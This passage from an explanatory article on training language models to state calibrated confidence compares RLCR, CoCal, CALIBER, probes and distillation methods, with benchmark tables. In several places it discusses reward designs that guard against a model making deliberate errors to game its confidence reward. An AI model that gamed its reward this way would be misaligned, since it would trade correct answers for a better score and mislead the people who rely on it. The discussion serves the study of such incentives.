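| Classifier, log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
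| Classifier, squared error | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the better classifier comes close to RLCR without changing any answers, though its ranking carries over less well to new subjects. The classifier requires a second 7-billion-parameter model in memory, both in training and in use. However, it only has to read the response, while RLCR also has to write its analysis.

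The linear probe takes far less compute but is not very useful here. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from stating the average accuracy of 63% every time. Other probes have done better. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, linear probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84 on trivia questions, depending on the layer and token they used. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on the same questions.

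Answer-token probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA and needed no extra model. Damani and colleagues judge it a poor method because the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning, which pushes the probabilities close to 100%. The probabilities are then badly calibrated, but they still rank the answers correctly relative to one another. If a developer can see token probabilities and has graded answers from the same subject, recalibrating the probabilities is worth trying before training a classifier.

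None of these methods rewards the answering model for deliberate errors, because its reward still depends only on correctness. A separate estimate can mark the model's guesses as doubtful, but it doesn't make the model guess less often.

### A companion trained on the same responses

Training a classifier normally requires collecting new graded responses, but correctness-only training already produces hundreds of thousands of them. Ni and colleagues use these in their method, CoCal (companion confidence calibration).

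During the language model's training, their software stores the hidden state of each response's last token, the average hidden state over the whole response, and whether the answer was right. A small neural network, the companion, then learns to predict a confidence from the two hidden states, without changing the language model. It trains on the data in the order the language model produced it, including the many mistakes from early in training.

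The target has two versions. The binary version uses 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group version replaces the 1 with the share of the question's eight responses that were right, but still gives wrong answers 0, so the target is too low on average. If six of eight responses are right, those six get 0.75 and the other two get 0, for an average of 0.56 when the true rate is 0.75. On mathematics, the group version's average confidence was 59%, below the accuracy of 64%.

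The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics. PostCal is a control that uses the same small network and targets but trains the network on new responses sampled from the finished model.

| Method | Accuracy, maths (%) | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9 | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 58.8 | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
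| Agreement among ten samples | 63.8 | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| PostCal, group version | 63.8 | 0.120 | 0.876 | 0.176 | 0.651 |
| CoCal, group version | 63.8 | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |

The binary version of CoCal did slightly better on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. Accuracy on the factual questions was about 31% for every method.

RLCR lost ten points of accuracy, more than in any earlier comparison. Nearly half of the loss came from AMC 2023, where RLCR solved 63.5% of problems and correctness-only training solved 85.8%. With Qwen3-14B, RLCR was at most two points behind on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and both AIME sets, so a ten-point loss isn't typical. DCPO's five-point loss is more surprising, because Ma and colleagues had found no loss with the same model and training data. DCPO rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately but trains one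 set of weights for both, and Ni and colleagues argue that sharing weights still lets the two tasks interfere. They ran DCPO as a baseline for their own method, so a less favourable setup could also explain the difference.

CoCal's advantage over PostCal was small on mathematics and larger on factual questions. On SQuAD, one of the factual sets, PostCal's average confidence (34%) was close to its accuracy (32%), but its confidence was too high for some answers and too low for others. Its ECE was 0.143, compared with 0.037 for CoCal, so the advantage wasn't simply due to lower overall confidence. Ni and colleagues credit the wider range of successes and failures in CoCal's training data. That is plausible, but PostCal also saw its data in random order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

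None of the factual sets was easy, with accuracy ranging from 11% to 57%, and overconfidence was the main risk. CoCal has not been tested on an easy new subject like CommonsenseQA, where RLCR was underconfident.

The companion adds very little computation. It trained in 15 seconds, after nearly 17 hours of training for the language model, and adds 0.2 milliseconds per response. PostCal needed another 14 hours to sample its responses. Using agreement among ten samples to rank answers worked slightly better than CoCal's group version on both subjects, but took almost nine times as long per question as generating a single response.

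A companion can also estimate confidence from the prompt alone, before the model answers. This version had an AUROC of 0.785 on mathematics and 0.650 on factual questions, both lower than the scores of the version that uses the finished response. It is still useful for sending hard questions to a stronger model, because the estimate takes under 50 milliseconds and a wasted attempt can take minutes.

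### One number before reasoning and one after

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, kept confidence in the output but asked for it twice. The model states one number before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Leaving out a separate format reward, the reward is

reward = *c* + [1 − (*q*₁ − *s*)²] + [1 − (*q*₂ − *c*)²]

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the first and second numbers, and *s* is the share of right responses among all responses to the same question. If 24 of 32 responses are right, the target for the first number is 75% in all 32, because the model states that number before its reasoning has produced an answer. The target for the second number is 100% in the 24 right responses and 0% in the other eight.

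CALIBER doesn't separate the answer from the reward for confidence, so it needs another protection against deliberate errors. Its terms for correctness and the second number add up to RLCR's reward plus a constant, and that reward never favours a deliberate error. The first number adds almost no incentive to answer wrongly, because its target is the same for every response in the group and GRPO reinforces only differences in reward between those responses.

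The shared target also caused the first number to collapse to a handful of values when Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, because that number's reward varied too little within each group to have much influence. They therefore trained only the first number for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Each cell in the table shows the result for the 7B model, then the 30B model. The models were trained on mathematics, and the last two columns are averages over GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. CALIBER's figures use the second number.

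| Training | Accuracy, maths (%) | ECE, maths | ECE, other three | AUROC, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.9 / 83.3 | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| RLCR | 78.6 / 82.6 | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.29 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| Number before reasoning only | 80.1 / 82.8 | 0.070 / 0.023 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| CALIBER | 78.0 / 81.7 | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.75 |

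CALIBER clearly improves calibration on other subjects but lowers accuracy by about one to two points compared with correctness-only training. The extra number adds only a few tokens. As with CoCal, the other subjects were all moderately or very hard, so the results don't show whether CALIBER would be underconfident on an easy subject.

It is less clear why the method works. Finlay and colleagues suggest that stating the first number makes the model judge whether it can solve the question, and that this judgement carries over to other subjects. The 30B model's first numbers don't support this, since they averaged 88% on SimpleQA, where only 5% of its answers were right, and about 93% on mathematics, where 82% were right. The second number averaged about 45% on SimpleQA, so nearly all the adjustment happened after the model had reasoned.

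Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three other subjects for both models, which supports matching each number to its own target. But Finlay and colleagues describe a 400-step warm-up for the swapped version. That matches CALIBER's schedule for the 7B model but not for the 30B model, where the differences were mostly larger.

### Teaching the model its own success rate

Repeated sampling gives a good separate estimate of confidence, but running it for every question takes a lot of compute. A model might instead learn to state that estimate in a single response. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested this on Gemma 3 4B, with a preregistered plan and stopping rule.

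The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Supervised training then taught the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence. Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

That filter ruined the experiment by removing nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to state high confidence almost every time. On new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rule for that result was to stop.

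A later, unplanned version used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. A control trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. The model still learned only two values. It stated 5% on about half the questions, where 22% of its answers were right, and 95% on nearly all the others, where 77% were right. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would fix the calibration on these questions, but it wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

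Accuracy was 49.7%, almost the same as in the failed version, which had excluded wrong answers from training. Training on wrong answers therefore probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Supervised training doesn't reward deliberate errors, but it can still change the answers.

The study compares the new AUROC with the 0.999 obtained from the ten samples and concludes that training recovered about three quarters of the available signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were right, which requires the answer key. Agreement among the samples is a weaker signal because a model can repeat the same wrong answer ten times. On Ni and colleagues' factual questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.739.

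On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after the repaired training. The trained model also wrote its answers in a different format that required a different parser, which could read only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 responses. The result comes from one model and one training run, so such a large gain needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### What a confidence number adds to a vote

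Confidence is especially useful when a system already samples several responses, because weighting the votes can overturn a narrow majority of doubtful answers.

Damani and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven datasets, it was more accurate than a plain vote, the single most confident response, or a vote weighted by the probability of the generated text. All the methods used responses from the same model, so the advantage came from the weights.

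The gain that Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 nano, from 73.1% to 78.3%, is harder to interpret because their prompt for the plain vote didn't ask for confidence. Some of the gain could therefore come from the different prompt. Counting the scored responses equally would have shown whether it did. They describe the experiment as a small illustration.

A separate estimate could also weight votes, as long as it depends on the particular response. An estimate made from the question alone gives every response about the same weight, so it hardly changes the result of the vote. For commercial models that return only text, the cheapest option is to have the model state its confidence in the same output as the answer, because a second step would need another call for each of the 16 responses.

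### Choosing between the two

A separate estimate is better when a developer controls the model and needs its full accuracy on hard reasoning. If the developer is already running correctness-only training, a companion like CoCal adds almost no overhead. It also returns a number for every response, so the model can't omit the number or write it in an unreadable form. For a finished model, the developer can start with answer-token probabilities or P(True) and correct them using graded answers. A full-size classifier makes sense mainly when the questions will stay close to the subject it was trained on.

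Having a model state its confidence in the same output as its answer is worth the loss in performance when the system using that number has access only to text, as with most commercial models, or already samples several responses for a vote. The loss is smallest for short answers and factual questions, where the available comparisons show little or no drop in accuracy. For hard mathematics with a small model, asking for confidence in a second step is safer, since asking in the main prompt lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B by about three points.

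Training a model to state its confidence with RLCR or CALIBER is most attractive when one model has to serve many subjects without access to its hidden states. On new subjects, RLCR's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the separate classifiers did, and CALIBER was better calibrated than RLCR. Because the measured loss of accuracy from RLCR ranges from almost nothing to ten points, the developer should first train the same model for correctness only and compare accuracy on the hardest questions it will face.
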